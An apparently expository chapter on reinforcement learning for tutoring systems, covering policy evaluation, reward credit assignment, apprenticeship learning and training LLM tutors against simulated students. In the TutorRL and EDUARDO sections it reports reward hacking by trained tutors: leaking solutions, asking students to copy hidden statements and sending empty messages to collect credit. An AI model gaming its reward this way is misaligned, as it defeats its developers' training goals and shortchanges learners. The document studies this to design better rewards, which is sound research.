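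Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n keeps the estimate within the range of gains that students actually had, but it adds a small bias. It also doesn't increase the number of students whose records match the policy being tested. Early rewards help more, because a reward after the third decision needs only the first three weights, while a learning gain measured at the end needs all of them.

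The alternative is to calculate the value from a model of how students learn. Shen and colleagues used the expected cumulative reward, which averages the policy's predicted value over the states in which students start:

$$\text{ECR}(\pi) = \sum_i \frac{N_i}{N}\,V^{\pi}(s_i)$$

Here N_i of the N students in the logs started in state s_i, and V is the total reward the model predicts from there. This estimate has far less variance than importance sampling, but it depends on the same model that produced the policy. If the model is wrong about worked examples, the same error will affect both the policy and its evaluation, so the evaluation won't reveal it.

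The estimate also tends to be too high, for the same reason that the best-scoring of ten tutors usually does worse when tested again. If two actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the higher estimate is on average 0.56 points too high. Choosing the best of many feature sets by their ECR adds to this overestimate. In the first Deep Thought experiment, 45 students received the policy with the best ECR and 22 received random decisions. The two groups averaged 79 and 75 on the exam, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.50).

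A more careful check is to simulate the new policy under several different models of learning and accept it only if it does well in all of them. But a policy for one fractions tutor did better than the existing sequence under several models, and students still did no better with it. The developers later found that the new students differed from those in the old records and that the problems came in a different order.

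### Immediate and delayed rewards in Deep Thought

In 2016 Shen and Chi used Deep Thought to test whether a policy works better when its training rewards are immediate or delayed. They trained policies with both kinds of reward and tried them on students, whom they divided into fast and slow learners by average response time on the first level. Fast learners did equally well with every policy, while slow learners caught up with them under an effective policy but learned significantly less under an ineffective one.

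Shen, Mostafavi and colleagues report four experiments, and one of them, a separate trial in autumn 2016, shows more closely how the choice of reward matters. The immediate reward after each level was the change in quiz score since the previous level. The delayed reward, given at the end, was the difference between the scores on levels 6 and 1. The five immediate rewards add up to the delayed one, much as the bonuses do in potential-based shaping. Without discounting, the total reward in a student's log is the same either way, and only the timing differs.

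Both versions also subtracted 300 points if a student quit. Raising the chance of quitting by one percentage point therefore reduced the reward about as much as lowering the final quiz score, which ran from 0 to 100, by three points. The goal of keeping students in the course may have shaped the policies as much as the goal of teaching them.

The policy trained on immediate rewards called for a worked example in 65 of its 86 rules, compared with only 18 of 66 for the policy trained on delayed rewards. The reward isn't the only difference between the two policies, because the researchers chose the features separately for each. Of the 106 students who took part, 94 finished. Their average exam scores were as follows, with the number of students in brackets.

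| Students | Immediate reward | Delayed reward | Random decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower half on level 1 | 91.0 (18) | 81.3 (18) | 62.2 (12) |
| Faster half on level 1 | 83.3 (16) | 92.4 (15) | 88.8 (15) |
| All | 87.5 (34) | 86.5 (33) | 77.0 (27) |

Across all students, the three groups did not differ significantly. Among the slower students, the policy trained on immediate rewards significantly beat random decisions (p = 0.01), but the one trained on delayed rewards did not (p = 0.21). Shen and colleagues concluded that immediate rewards are more effective and used only those in their next two experiments. But the two policies did not differ significantly from each other among the slower students (p = 0.75), and the delayed-reward policy had the higher average among the faster ones. The fact that only one policy significantly beat random decisions doesn't mean it is better than the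 other.

The faster half of students benefited from the learned policy in the first experiment, but the slower half benefited in the autumn 2016 trial and the one after it. The researchers called whichever half had benefited the "responsive" group, so the label can't be used to predict who will benefit. A statistical test for a difference between the halves doesn't depend on the label, and it was significant in all three experiments. Some students are therefore probably more sensitive to the policy than others, but response time on the first level seems a poor way to predict which ones.

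### Dividing a late reward among the steps

Deep Thought had a quiz at every level. If the only measurement is the learning gain at the end, an algorithm can estimate how much each decision contributed to that gain and train the policy on those estimates as if they were immediate rewards.

Suppose Anna gets a worked example and then a hard problem, and her gain is 1. Ben gets the same worked example and then an easy problem, and his gain is 0. If the contributions simply add up, then

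$$r_{\text{example}} + r_{\text{hard}} = 1, \qquad r_{\text{example}} + r_{\text{easy}} = 0$$

With two equations and three unknowns, many answers fit. The worked example may have contributed nothing and the hard problem 1, or the worked example may have contributed 1, the hard problem nothing and the easy problem −1. The hard problem did more good than the easy one in both cases, but whether the worked example helped depends on which answer is right.

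Gaussian-process inference, a method that predates InferNet, chooses between such answers, which fit the test scores equally well, by adding an assumption. It treats the unknown contributions as random quantities that are usually small and that are similar for similar states and actions. It then calculates the most probable contributions given the totals. If the three contributions in the example are assumed beforehand to be independent and equally uncertain, each with an average of zero, the answer is 1/3 for the worked example, 2/3 for the hard problem and −1/3 for the easy one. Of all the answers that match the totals, this one has the smallest sum of squares.

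The method's running time grows with the cube of the number of data points, so ten times as much data takes a thousand times as long. It also needs all the data at once, so it can't be used for a tutor that keeps learning as it teaches.

InferNet, which Sanz Ausin and colleagues built to overcome these limits, uses a neural network f with adjustable weights θ. The network takes the state and action at one step and predicts the reward for that step. Nobody knows the correct reward for a single step, so training compares only the totals:

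$$L(\theta) = \left(R - \sum_{t=1}^{T} f(s_t, a_t \mid \theta)\right)^2$$

where R is the delayed reward. If a student's gain is 0.5 and the predictions for her 20 steps add up to 0.3, the loss is 0.04, and training adjusts the weights to bring the total closer to 0.5. The same network makes the predictions for every step and every student. An action that often appears in successful lessons and seldom in unsuccessful ones will therefore get a higher reward.

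On the small grid where Q-learning had failed with a delayed reward, it did as well with InferNet's predicted rewards as with the true immediate rewards. Sanz Ausin and colleagues also tested InferNet on 40 Atari games. Its rewards beat the delayed reward in 32 games and matched or beat the true immediate rewards in eight. When the researchers added random noise to the rewards, InferNet still beat the delayed reward in 30 games and matched or beat the immediate rewards in 23. InferNet probably compared better with the immediate rewards under noise because it averages over many episodes, while an agent trained on noisy immediate rewards learns from each error.

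Noise also affected the Gaussian-process estimates more than InferNet's. On the grid, when rewards were inferred from fixed records, it raised the typical error from 0.15 to 0.5 for the Gaussian process and from 0.13 to 0.2 for InferNet. Both methods needed about 150 recorded episodes to find the best route, compared with ten when the true immediate rewards were available. The grid has only 98 squares and three actions, so a tutor whose state includes a hundred features of a student's work will need many more records.

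More records don't always show how to divide the reward among the tutor's decisions. Suppose the old tutor gave every student exactly ten worked examples and ten problems to solve. Adding 1 to the predicted reward of each worked example and subtracting 1 from that of each problem would leave every total unchanged, so the error wouldn't affect the loss. But the predicted total for a new policy that showed 20 worked examples and no problems would be 20 points too high. Logs with varied mixtures of examples and problems would rule out this error, but with 306 totals and thousands of individual decisions, others will remain.

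Students who are already strong answer quickly and correctly, and they may also have high gains. The network can therefore fit the totals by giving high predicted rewards to quick, correct answers, whatever the tutor did. A policy trained on those rewards would favour easy problems, even though the original reward was a real learning gain.

Dividing the reward among decisions may matter less for tutors than for longer tasks. In *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, Islam (2026) trained a program to predict the decisions people made in successful cases, weighting each decision by its share of the outcome as estimated by a Gaussian process. Replacing these shares with a single weight for the whole sequence lowered one measure of how well the predictions matched the real decisions by 30% on hospital records, which averaged 65 steps, but by only 0.5% on records from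 a probability tutor, where each student made ten decisions. This result concerns predicting decisions rather than improving learning, but it suggests that dividing the reward helps little in a short course with few decisions.

### Decisions about problems and decisions about steps

Tutors make decisions about whole problems and about single steps. A probability tutor may first decide whether the student should solve the next problem, study a worked example or share the work with the tutor. If they share it, the tutor decides at every step whether to ask the student for the next line or provide it. In a course of 12 problems with ten steps each, a policy that treats all these decisions as one long list could have to make 120 of them before the test.

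Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits the decisions between two policies. The upper one chooses how to present each problem, and the lower one handles the steps within it. The upper policy uses Q-learning, but each update goes from one problem to the next and uses the reward for the whole problem. Credit then passes back through only 12 decisions instead of 120, so with γ = 0.99 the reward from a final test keeps about 89% of its value instead of 30%.

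The two policies also need separate rewards. One way is to divide the learning gain among the problems and then divide each problem's share among its steps. Each division has fewer parts than dividing the gain among all the steps at once, but an error in the first carries over to the second. If a problem gets credit for learning that came from an earlier one, all its steps will look better than they were.

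Researchers at North Carolina State University reported a classroom test in 2019 of a two-level policy trained with rewards inferred by a Gaussian process. Students learned more with it than with a deep Q-network policy or with random decisions. The deep Q-network policy also used a different learning algorithm, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of having two levels.

A hierarchy of decisions determines which policy makes which choices, while a hierarchical reward determines how the score is computed, for example by counting teaching quality only when the mathematics is correct. Either can be used without the other, so a tutor with a single policy can have a hierarchical reward, and a tutor with two policies can be trained on the post-test alone.

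### How often learned policies have won

By the end of 2018, researchers had run about 40 controlled experiments comparing learned policies for sequencing lessons with other methods. In 21 of them, a learned policy beat every alternative on at least one outcome, usually a post-test score or the time to reach mastery. In four, it helped only the weaker students, and in another four, it beat some alternatives but not others. Ten experiments found no clear difference, and in one, a learned policy did worse.

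The success of learned policies depended heavily on what the tutor was teaching. They beat the alternatives in 11 of 14 experiments with vocabulary and similar material, where each item is nearly independent of the rest. When the tutor chose between activities such as worked examples and problem solving, learned policies beat the alternatives outright in 4 of 10 experiments and helped only weaker students in another 4. When the tutor had to order topics that build on one another, no learned policy beat every alternative.

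Vocabulary tutors could draw on decades of research into forgetting. In 1972 the psychologist Richard Atkinson described a tutor for German words. It modeled each word as unlearned, temporarily learned or permanently learned. The reward was one point for each word permanently learned at the end, as a delayed test would show. The tutor chose the word most likely to become permanently learned after one more showing, and it taught successfully. Policies that used an earlier model without forgetting generally did no better than their baselines. For topics such as fractions, nobody has an equally good model of how learning one thing affects learning the next.

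The count of 21 wins probably overstates how well the method works. Of the 24 experiments with a clear benefit, overall or for some students, 17 compared the learned policy only with random decisions or with other learned policies of unproven quality. Only about a third of the experiments without a clear benefit used such weak comparisons. Random decisions are a fair baseline when both options are sensible, as they are in Deep Thought, but beating them doesn't show that a learned policy is better than a good teacher's rule. Learned policies also succeeded less often in real classrooms than in laboratories, with only three of 15 classroom experiments finding an overall advantage. Researchers may also have left some failures unpublished.

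These experiments also show that policies tend to achieve what their reward measures. Shen, Mostafavi and colleagues describe RLATES, a tutor for database design whose reward was the time students took. Students finished significantly faster than with a comparable tutor but did no better in the exam. In *Improving Learning & Reducing Time*, Shen, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2018) trained one policy to raise learning gains and another to save time. Each achieved its aim among students who started with low competence, but neither made a significant difference to students who started out strong.

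### Learning goals from students' choices

Someone has to write each of the rewards described so far. Apprenticeship learning avoids this by training a policy to imitate people who are good at a task. Some versions first infer the reward those people seem to be pursuing. For example, if students who have just made several mistakes usually ask for a worked example, even though it takes longer, they probably value understanding more than speed.

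The method in *A Generalized Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Modeling Heterogeneous Student Pedagogical Strategies* allows for different goals among students, since some want to learn and others want to finish quickly. It starts with several random policies, one for each supposed group of students. It calculates how likely each student's choices would be under each policy, retrains each policy on the students who fit it best, and repeats. For example, if two groups are the same size and their policies pick worked examples 70% and 40% of the time, a student who chose worked examples eight times out of ten has about a 96% chance of belonging to the first group.

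With only 53 students' records, the framework predicted students' choices better than two reinforcement learning policies trained on thousands of records. The comparison favored the framework because the other two policies were trained to raise learning gains, and a policy that improves on students' choices should differ from those choices.

Islam's classroom trial is a better test because it measured learning. It is one of the few newer trials of a learned teaching policy, along with the five-month trial in Taipei. The 104 students took tests before and after using a probability tutor. In two of the three groups, students chose how to work on each problem, and the tutor stepped in only when their choice differed from its policy's. One policy came from apprenticeship learning and the other from conservative Q-learning, which is trained on a reward but lowers the estimated value of actions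 that are rare in the logs. The third group had the same kinds of activity without adaptive guidance or choice.

All three groups learned. Students with the apprenticeship policy scored significantly higher after the course than those without adaptive guidance, after adjusting for the pre-test (p = 0.017). They also scored higher than students with the reward-trained policy, but the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.048), and the difference was not significant on the other four measures of learning. All of these tests were one-sided, meaning they can detect a difference only in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double the two p-values, to 0.034 and 0.096, and the second result would no longer be significant.

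The apprenticeship policy overruled 28% of students' choices and mostly sent them to solve problems alone. The reward-trained policy overruled 67%, nearly always in favour of worked examples, and never chose shared work. Students with the apprenticeship policy also spent significantly longer in the tutor. Their better scores could therefore come from better decisions, more practice, or more control over how they worked.

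The main weakness of apprenticeship learning is that it assumes people choose well. Students often don't. Those in the physics classes felt they learned more from lectures, although they learned less. If they could choose, many would probably pick lectures, and a policy trained on their choices would pick lectures too. Even when a student's choices are perfectly consistent, they don't identify a single goal, because very different rewards can lead to the same choices. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, so the algorithm needs further assumptions to rule it out.

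To keep the tutor from copying poor choices, designers select which students it imitates. The 53 records came from students with positive learning outcomes, and Islam found that adding weaker records without ranking them by quality made the predictions worse. But selecting students reintroduces a hand-written reward, because someone has to choose the test and formula used to decide who is worth imitating. A high learning gain also doesn't prove that the student's choices were good. The fast learners in Shen and Chi's experiment did equally well with every policy. If many of the selected students are like them, the tutor will copy their habits without evidence that those habits helped them learn.

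## Simulated students: rewarding what the student can do afterwards

Deep Thought only chose between a few prepared activities, so its policy could learn something from the records of a few hundred students. An LLM tutor can write a practically unlimited number of replies at each turn, so old records rarely contain the reply a new tutor would give. Designers of LLM tutors therefore usually train them with a simulated student, most often another language model.

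These tutors also need too much practice to be trained with real students. In EDUARDO, the training method of Macina and colleagues, each step uses 16 mathematics problems and 16 dialogues about each, and a typical run has 100 steps. That makes 25,600 lessons, each followed by 16 attempts at a test problem. A school of 500 students, each taking one lesson a week, would need about a year to supply the lessons alone. With a simulated student, the whole run takes 10 to 12 hours.

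### One training step

A common training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train a tutor now known as TutorRL.

Each step starts with a problem. The tutor and the simulated student hold eight separate conversations about it, which differ because both models choose their words partly at random. Each conversation gets a single score at the end. The algorithm then works out how each score compares with the others in the group:

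$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}{\text{sd}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}$$

R_i is the score of dialogue i, sd is the standard deviation, and A_i is called the advantage. Suppose the eight scores are 0.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. Their mean is 0.45 and their standard deviation is 0.19, so the best dialogue has an advantage of about 1.8 and the two worst have advantages of about −1.3. The algorithm adjusts the tutor's weights to make it more likely to write what it wrote in the dialogues with positive advantages and less likely to write what it wrote in the others. The adjustment uses only the tutor's sentences, because the simulated student is not being trained.

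Comparing each dialogue's score with the average for dialogues about the same problem removes the effect of difficulty, since a score of 0.4 may be excellent on a hard problem and poor on an easy one. This doesn't require estimating how promising each state is.

GRPO doesn't solve the credit assignment problem, though. Every sentence the tutor wrote in a dialogue gets the same advantage, so a misleading hint becomes more likely if the dialogue happened to end well. Over thousands of dialogues, misleading hints should turn up more often in those that end badly, so the errors should mostly average out. If all eight dialogues on a problem get the same score, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to training. This happens with problems that the student always or never solves, so Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues kept only those that their simulated student solved in 1% to 60%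 of its attempts without a tutor.

### Rewarding the student's next answer

The algorithm still needs a score. One of the simplest outcomes to reward is whether the student gets the next question right, which Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, used as half of their reward. They didn't generate the student's answer. Instead, a language model adapted for knowledge tracing read the conversation up to the tutor's latest message and estimated the probability that the student would respond correctly. GPT-4o also rated the message against a list of teaching principles, such as finding the student's mistake and not giving away the final answer. The score of a message was

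$$s = \lambda y + (1-\lambda)\,r$$

where y is the predicted probability of a correct response, r is GPT-4o's rating on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ was 0.5 in the main experiment.

For each point in a conversation, they collected possible replies from human tutors, GPT-4o and two smaller models, and made a training pair from any two replies whose scores differed by more than 0.1. They then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 9,700 of these pairs using direct preference optimisation, which makes the better reply in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. Unlike GRPO, this method uses a fixed set of replies, so the tutor never practises a whole conversation.

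The average predicted chance of a correct student response was 0.65 after the trained tutor's messages, compared with 0.49 after GPT-4o's and 0.45 after human tutors'. The trained tutor and GPT-4o had almost the same average rating for teaching quality.

It achieved this mainly by asking easier questions. In one of the paper's examples, a shopkeeper buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 for half a dozen, and the student has muddled the profit. GPT-4o worked out the profit on half a dozen and asked for the total, and the student's predicted chance of success was 0.59. The trained tutor asked what $50 divided by 2 is, and the predicted chance was 0.84. GPT-4o also graded the replies and gave both full marks for teaching, so their scores would be 0.795 and 0.92. The difference of 0.125 comes entirely from the easier question and is large enough to form a training pair.

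A smaller step was probably right for this student, who had already failed twice. But the reward favours it just as much for a student who could have managed the larger one. Scarlatos and colleagues found that most of the tutor's questions still required some thought, though a few required only simple arithmetic. The reward is a prediction of practice success and has the same weakness, since a student can answer a long series of small questions correctly without learning which question to ask next.

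It is also unclear whether the model's predictions hold for human students. The dialogues came from MathDial, a collection in which people played the tutors and GPT-3.5 played the students, so the tutor learned to help a language model answer. Two university students ranked replies by how likely they were to produce a correct response, and on average they preferred the trained tutor's. However, the correlation between their rankings was only 0.06, where 0 is chance, so their preference is weak evidence that the predictions apply to people.

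### Testing the student on the same problem

TutorRL's reward depends on the whole dialogue. The tutor, a model with 7 billion parameters, talks with the simulated student for at most 16 turns. The student is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024. It then attempts the problem several times with the conversation still in view, and the share of correct answers is its solve rate. Other language models judge whether the tutor leaked the solution and whether its help was appropriate. The reward is

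$$R = \text{solve rate} - \lambda \times \begin{cases}1 & \text{if any judge rejects the dialogue}\\0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where λ now sets the size of the penalty.

The right penalty depends on how much the tutor gains by giving the answer. Suppose a student solves the problem 95% of the time after being told the answer, and 40% of the time after good hints. With λ = 0.5, telling earns 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, which is more than the 0.40 for hints. With λ = 0.75, telling earns only 0.20. The penalty has to be larger than 0.55 here, but a much smaller one would be enough for a student who learns quickly from hints.

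Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained tutors with several values of λ and tested them on 500 new problems. The first column of figures shows how many percentage points the student's solve rate rose from before the dialogue to after it.

| Tutor | Rise in solve rate | Dialogues with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
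| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Judges only, no reward for solving | 7.6 | 3.4% |

Training without a penalty tripled the rate of leaks. The tutor trained this way has the largest rise in solve rate, but much of that rise must come from the student repeating answers the tutor gave away. Some tutors with a low penalty avoided stating the answer outright but left the student only a last step such as 2 + 3. Larger penalties reduced leaks overall, but leaks were more common at λ = 1.0 than at 0.75, so some of the differences between neighbouring rows are probably due to chance.

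In the bottom row, the tutor is rewarded only for satisfying the judges. It rarely leaks anything, but its student improves less than with the untrained tutor. Adding the reward for solving trains the tutor to help the student as well as avoid leaks.

TutorRL's reward did not check whether the tutor's statements were true. In *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar, 2026), GPT-5 checked 1,000 replies from each of several tutors and judged 39.8% of TutorRL's to be factually correct. GPT-5's own replies scored 96.2%, but GPT-5 was also the judge. TutorRL's errors may not come from the reward, because small models make many mistakes anyway. When Macina and colleagues had another model rate factual accuracy from 1 to 5, TutorRL got 2.66 and the model it started from got 2.40.

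### A new problem with the tutor's words hidden

In TutorRL, telling the student the answer raises the tutor's solve-rate reward but also incurs a penalty. EDUARDO (Macina et al., October 2026) changes the test so that the tutor gains less by telling.

The test uses a new problem with the same structure as the one in the lesson. For example, the tutor helps the student find the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 53, and in the test the student has to find the same sum for 34,034, which is 50. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote these variants, and the researchers kept one only if the same model, starting afresh, got the intended answer. This left 8,671 pairs of problems.

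Before the test, the training program also replaces everything the tutor said with the word "hidden". The simulated student can still read its own side of the conversation, so the tutor's explanations can help on the test only if the student restated them in some form in its own messages. This combination is a masked near-transfer post-test.

Two gates complete the reward. The tutor fails the first if it makes a mathematical error, confirms a wrong step or leaves a student's mistake standing. It fails the second if it hands over the solution, which includes naming the key method before the student has tried anything or leaving the student only the arithmetic. Phrasing the hint as a question makes no difference. A language model checks each gate three times and the majority decides. The reward is

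$$R = \begin{cases} \Delta \times e & \text{if the tutor passes both gates and } \Delta > 0\\ \Delta & \text{if it passes both gates and } \Delta \le 0\\ -0.2 & \text{if it fails either gate}\end{cases}$$

Δ is the normalised learning gain when the student's performance rises and the plain difference when it falls. The factor e, between 0 and 1, reduces the reward when the tutor writes more than 150 tokens (short pieces of text) in a message or more than 512 in its private reasoning before the message.

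In the prime factor example, the student solved the new problem in 3 of 16 attempts before any lesson, a rate of 0.1875. Suppose that after the lesson it solves 9 of 16, or 0.5625. The gain is

$$\Delta = \frac{0.5625 - 0.1875}{1 - 0.1875} \approx 0.46$$

Suppose also that the tutor wrote four messages of 100 tokens and one of 300. The long message is twice the limit, so the formula for e halves its value. The formula also weights every message by its length, which gives e = (400 × 1 + 300 × 0.5) / 700 ≈ 0.79, as long as the private reasoning stays within its own limit. If the tutor passed both gates, the reward is 0.46 × 0.79 ≈ 0.36.

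If the tutor had opened the lesson by telling the student to factorise the number, it would have failed the second gate and earned −0.2, however well the student did in the test. If it had passed both gates but the student had solved only 2 of 16, the reward would have been 0.125 − 0.1875 ≈ −0.06. So failing a gate earns less than teaching this problem badly. This isn't always true on easier problems, where a drop in the student's success rate from 0.50 to 0.25 earns the tutor −0.25, slightly less than the −0.2 for handing over the answer.

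During development, Macina and colleagues saw tutors get around the hiding of their words by stating something and asking the student to repeat it. The program then hides the tutor's sentence but leaves the student's copy. The first gate now also rejects dialogues in which the tutor asks for such repetition. In another kind of reward hacking, the tutor sent messages with no content and was rewarded for whatever the student worked out alone.

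### What each part of the reward changed

Macina and colleagues trained four versions of a 4-billion-parameter tutor to find out what each part of the reward does. One version used the full reward, and the others each left out one part. All four then taught the same simulated student on 494 new problems. The last column of the table comes from a separate test on MathDial and shows how often an automatic rater of teaching quality preferred the tutor's reply to the human teacher's reply at the same point in the dialogue.

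| Version | Gain on the new problem | Solution handover | Preferred to the human reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Without hiding the tutor's words | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |
| Without a new problem in the test | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Before training | 0.10 | 17% | 30% |

The simulated student gained between 0.23 and 0.25 from each of the four trained tutors, give or take about 0.04. Handover was twice as common without the gates, a difference far larger than the uncertainty from the choice of test problems. The 13% handover rate is less impressive than it looks, because 27% of that tutor's messages reached the student empty after its private reasoning had used up the space, and a tutor can't hand over anything in an empty message. The untrained tutor sent 70% of its messages empty, so its 17% rate means little too, and part of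 the improvement from training is that the tutor learned to finish its messages.

The simulated student's gain levels off at about 0.24 whether it works out the solution or copies it, so the gain alone gives a designer no reason to prefer the first tutor to the second. The Turkish trial suggests that people learn less when a chatbot gives them answers, but the simulated test misses this harm, which its designers most wanted to prevent.

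This also explains why the tutor keeps a habit that doesn't lower its reward. GRPO and similar methods change the tutor only when some dialogues in a group score better than others. Suppose the tutor gives away the solution in 10 of 16 dialogues and the student gains 0.24 in all 16. The group average is also 0.24, so no dialogue has an advantage and the habit persists. With the gates, the 10 dialogues earn −0.2 each and the average falls to about −0.04. The six in which the tutor didn't give away the solution are now 0.28 above the average, the others are 0.17 below it, and the tutor begins to change. The gates penalize telling, while the new problem and the hidden messages only remove the reward for it.

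The tutor trained with the full reward still gave away the solution in 31% of dialogues. Different models judged the gates during training and the final test, so the training judge may have let some of these handovers through. Larger tutors trained in the same way had rates between 9% and 32%. The best of them, with 27 billion parameters, already had a rate of 9% before training, so the reward did not lower it.

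Training also changed how the largest tutor taught. In simulated lessons based on real tutoring sessions, it asked students to justify their reasoning in 21.8% of its moves, up from 9.0%, and explanations fell from 18.5% to 3.9%. Justification isn't part of the reward, but a student who explains a step leaves a written record that can help in the test.

The same tutor stopped assigning any independent work. Good teachers withdraw their help as students improve, so that the students get used to managing alone. The benefit shows up over several problems, but EDUARDO's episodes cover only one. Handing over solutions also had no effect on the reward when there were no gates, yet that habit persisted. Independent work probably disappeared because it uses up one of at most 11 tutor turns, which the tutor could have spent getting the student to write down something useful for the test. To bring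 it back, an episode would have to run over several problems and end with one that the student solves alone. A penalty for too much help wouldn't have that effect.

The experiment has limits that Macina and colleagues mostly acknowledge. They trained each version only once, with one random seed (the starting point for the program's random choices), and at one model size. A second run might give different handover rates, and the uncertainty quoted above covers only the choice of problems. All training used one frozen student, a model whose weights never change, so a tutor may have learned that model's particular weaknesses. No human learner took part, and they instructed the simulated student that it would do best to collaborate with the teacher, whereas many real students would rather finish quickly.

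### How simulated students differ from real ones

The simulated post-test is useful only if the program learns from a good lesson for roughly the same reasons people do. A language model that plays a beginner usually already knows the material. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the model can't "unknow" a method, so expert knowledge still shapes its reasoning even when it is told to act as a novice.

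Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested what happens when such a student gets feedback. They gave a model a problem and a wrong answer that came from a known misconception, such as adding the tops and the bottoms of two fractions separately. The model had to play the student who had given that answer. It then received one of three kinds of feedback: an explanation that addressed the misconception, an explanation that addressed a different one, or just the news that the answer was wrong. A student with a real misconception should change her mind mostly after the first kind. The measure is

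$$\text{selective flip score} = F_T - \tfrac{1}{2}(F_M + F_G)$$

where each F is the share of students who switch to the correct answer, after targeted feedback (T), misdirected feedback (M) and generic feedback (G).

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that plays the student in both TutorRL and EDUARDO, the shares on arithmetic problems were 0.73, 0.68 and 0.59. The score is therefore 0.73 − 0.635 ≈ 0.09, close to zero. Qwen3-4B corrected itself more than 90% of the time after any kind of feedback. Do and colleagues found scores near zero across seven models with between 4 and 120 billion parameters. Any sign of disagreement seemed to make the models stop playing the student and solve the problem properly.

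A tutor trained on such a student gains little by finding out what the student misunderstands. It succeeds 73% of the time when its diagnosis of the mistake is correct and 68% of the time when it is wrong. A difference of five percentage points is hard to detect over eight dialogues.

EDUARDO avoids part of this problem. Its student makes its own mistakes, on problems it usually gets wrong, instead of role-playing a misconception. Because these mistakes are real, just saying "try again" should help less. But the student is still a language model, and a tutor that learns to correct its mistakes may not be able to correct a child's.

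*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated students with real ones, using dialogues from Eedi, a learning platform where human tutors help middle-school students with mathematics by text chat. At each point in a conversation, a simulator wrote the student's next message, and the researchers compared it with what the student had written. When the real student made a mistake, GPT-4.1, given nearly the same instructions as TutorRL's student, made the same mistake only 2% of the time. A small model trained on real dialogues matched only 8% of the mistakes.

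This is a hard test, since even the same student might not repeat her mistake on another day. But the trained model also did better on a much easier test, matching the kind of message the student sent, such as a mathematical answer or a question. It did so 66% of the time, compared with 50% for GPT-4.1. So instructions alone don't seem to be enough to make a language model behave like a student.

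Studies of other kinds of simulated student have found similar problems. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports that strong models outperform average students, and that telling a model to do worse can lower its scores without making it err the way learners do. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) describes interviews in which teachers who had tutored simulated students said the students' language was too complex and their emotional responses were lacking. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025), a review, adds that simulated students rarely make spontaneous mistakes and manage long-term memory badly. A tutor trained on them gets no practice with students who are bored or upset, or who have forgotten last week's lesson.

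One remedy, proposed in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), is to remove some of the model's knowledge so that it has something to learn. Do and colleagues instead rewarded a simulator for correcting itself after targeted feedback and penalised it for doing so after the other two kinds of feedback. Training on examples of this behaviour raised the selective flip score by up to 0.56. But the highest possible score isn't necessarily the most realistic, because a real student who made a careless slip may well find it when a teacher says only that the answer is wrong.

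A simulator used for training mainly has to rank tutors' moves in the same order that human learning would, so it doesn't have to resemble a student in every way. It matters much more that the simulated student learns less when given too much help than that it spells like a real one. The most direct check would be to have several tutors teach both the simulator and real students, and see whether the same tutors do best with both. Without such a check, a better result with simulated students is a reason to try a tutor on people but weak evidence of what they will learn. *AdaTutor* (2026), which used simulated students to compare teaching strategies, states that its results "do not demonstrate human learning".

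### Simulators trained on real records

In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built simulators from the records of real learners in chess, English as a second language and mathematics. A single learner leaves few records; in the English data, the typical learner had written three essays. The researchers therefore trained one model for each subject on the pooled records of 100 or 200 learners, then trained a separate copy of it further on the records of each of 60 other learners.

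They measured fidelity and responsiveness. Fidelity is how well the simulator reproduces a learner's actual response, such as a chess player's move. Responsiveness is how often the simulator reaches the correct answer after reading a tutor's guidance on a mistake. The table compares these simulators with GPT-5.4, which simulated each learner using a description and examples of that learner's work.

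| Subject | Fidelity, StudentSim | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness, StudentSim | Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| English | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Mathematics | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.71 |

Real records clearly improved the simulator's fidelity in chess, where it had 1,000 records for each player. In mathematics, it had about 150 for each student, and the improvement was under three percentage points.

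The responsiveness figures are harder to interpret because a higher number isn't always more realistic. A mathematics student who corrected 92% of her mistakes after one explanation, for example, would be remarkably good. Responsiveness measures whether the simulator reached the correct answer, not whether it did what the real learner did next. In chess and mathematics, a language model wrote the guidance, so there is no record of how the real learner would have responded to it. A simulator that corrected every mistake after any explanation would have perfect responsiveness, but Do and colleagues would call it unfaithful.

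Yang and colleagues then used the chess simulator to train a tutor with GRPO. In each episode, the tutor saw a position and a bad move that a real player had made there, and wrote an explanation. The simulator read the explanation and chose a new move. Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, measured how much better the new move was. The reward was based on this improvement, multiplied by one score for describing the board accurately and another for following the intended teaching style. The researchers used the simulator trained on all the players together, so the tutor learned to help players in general rather than one in particular.

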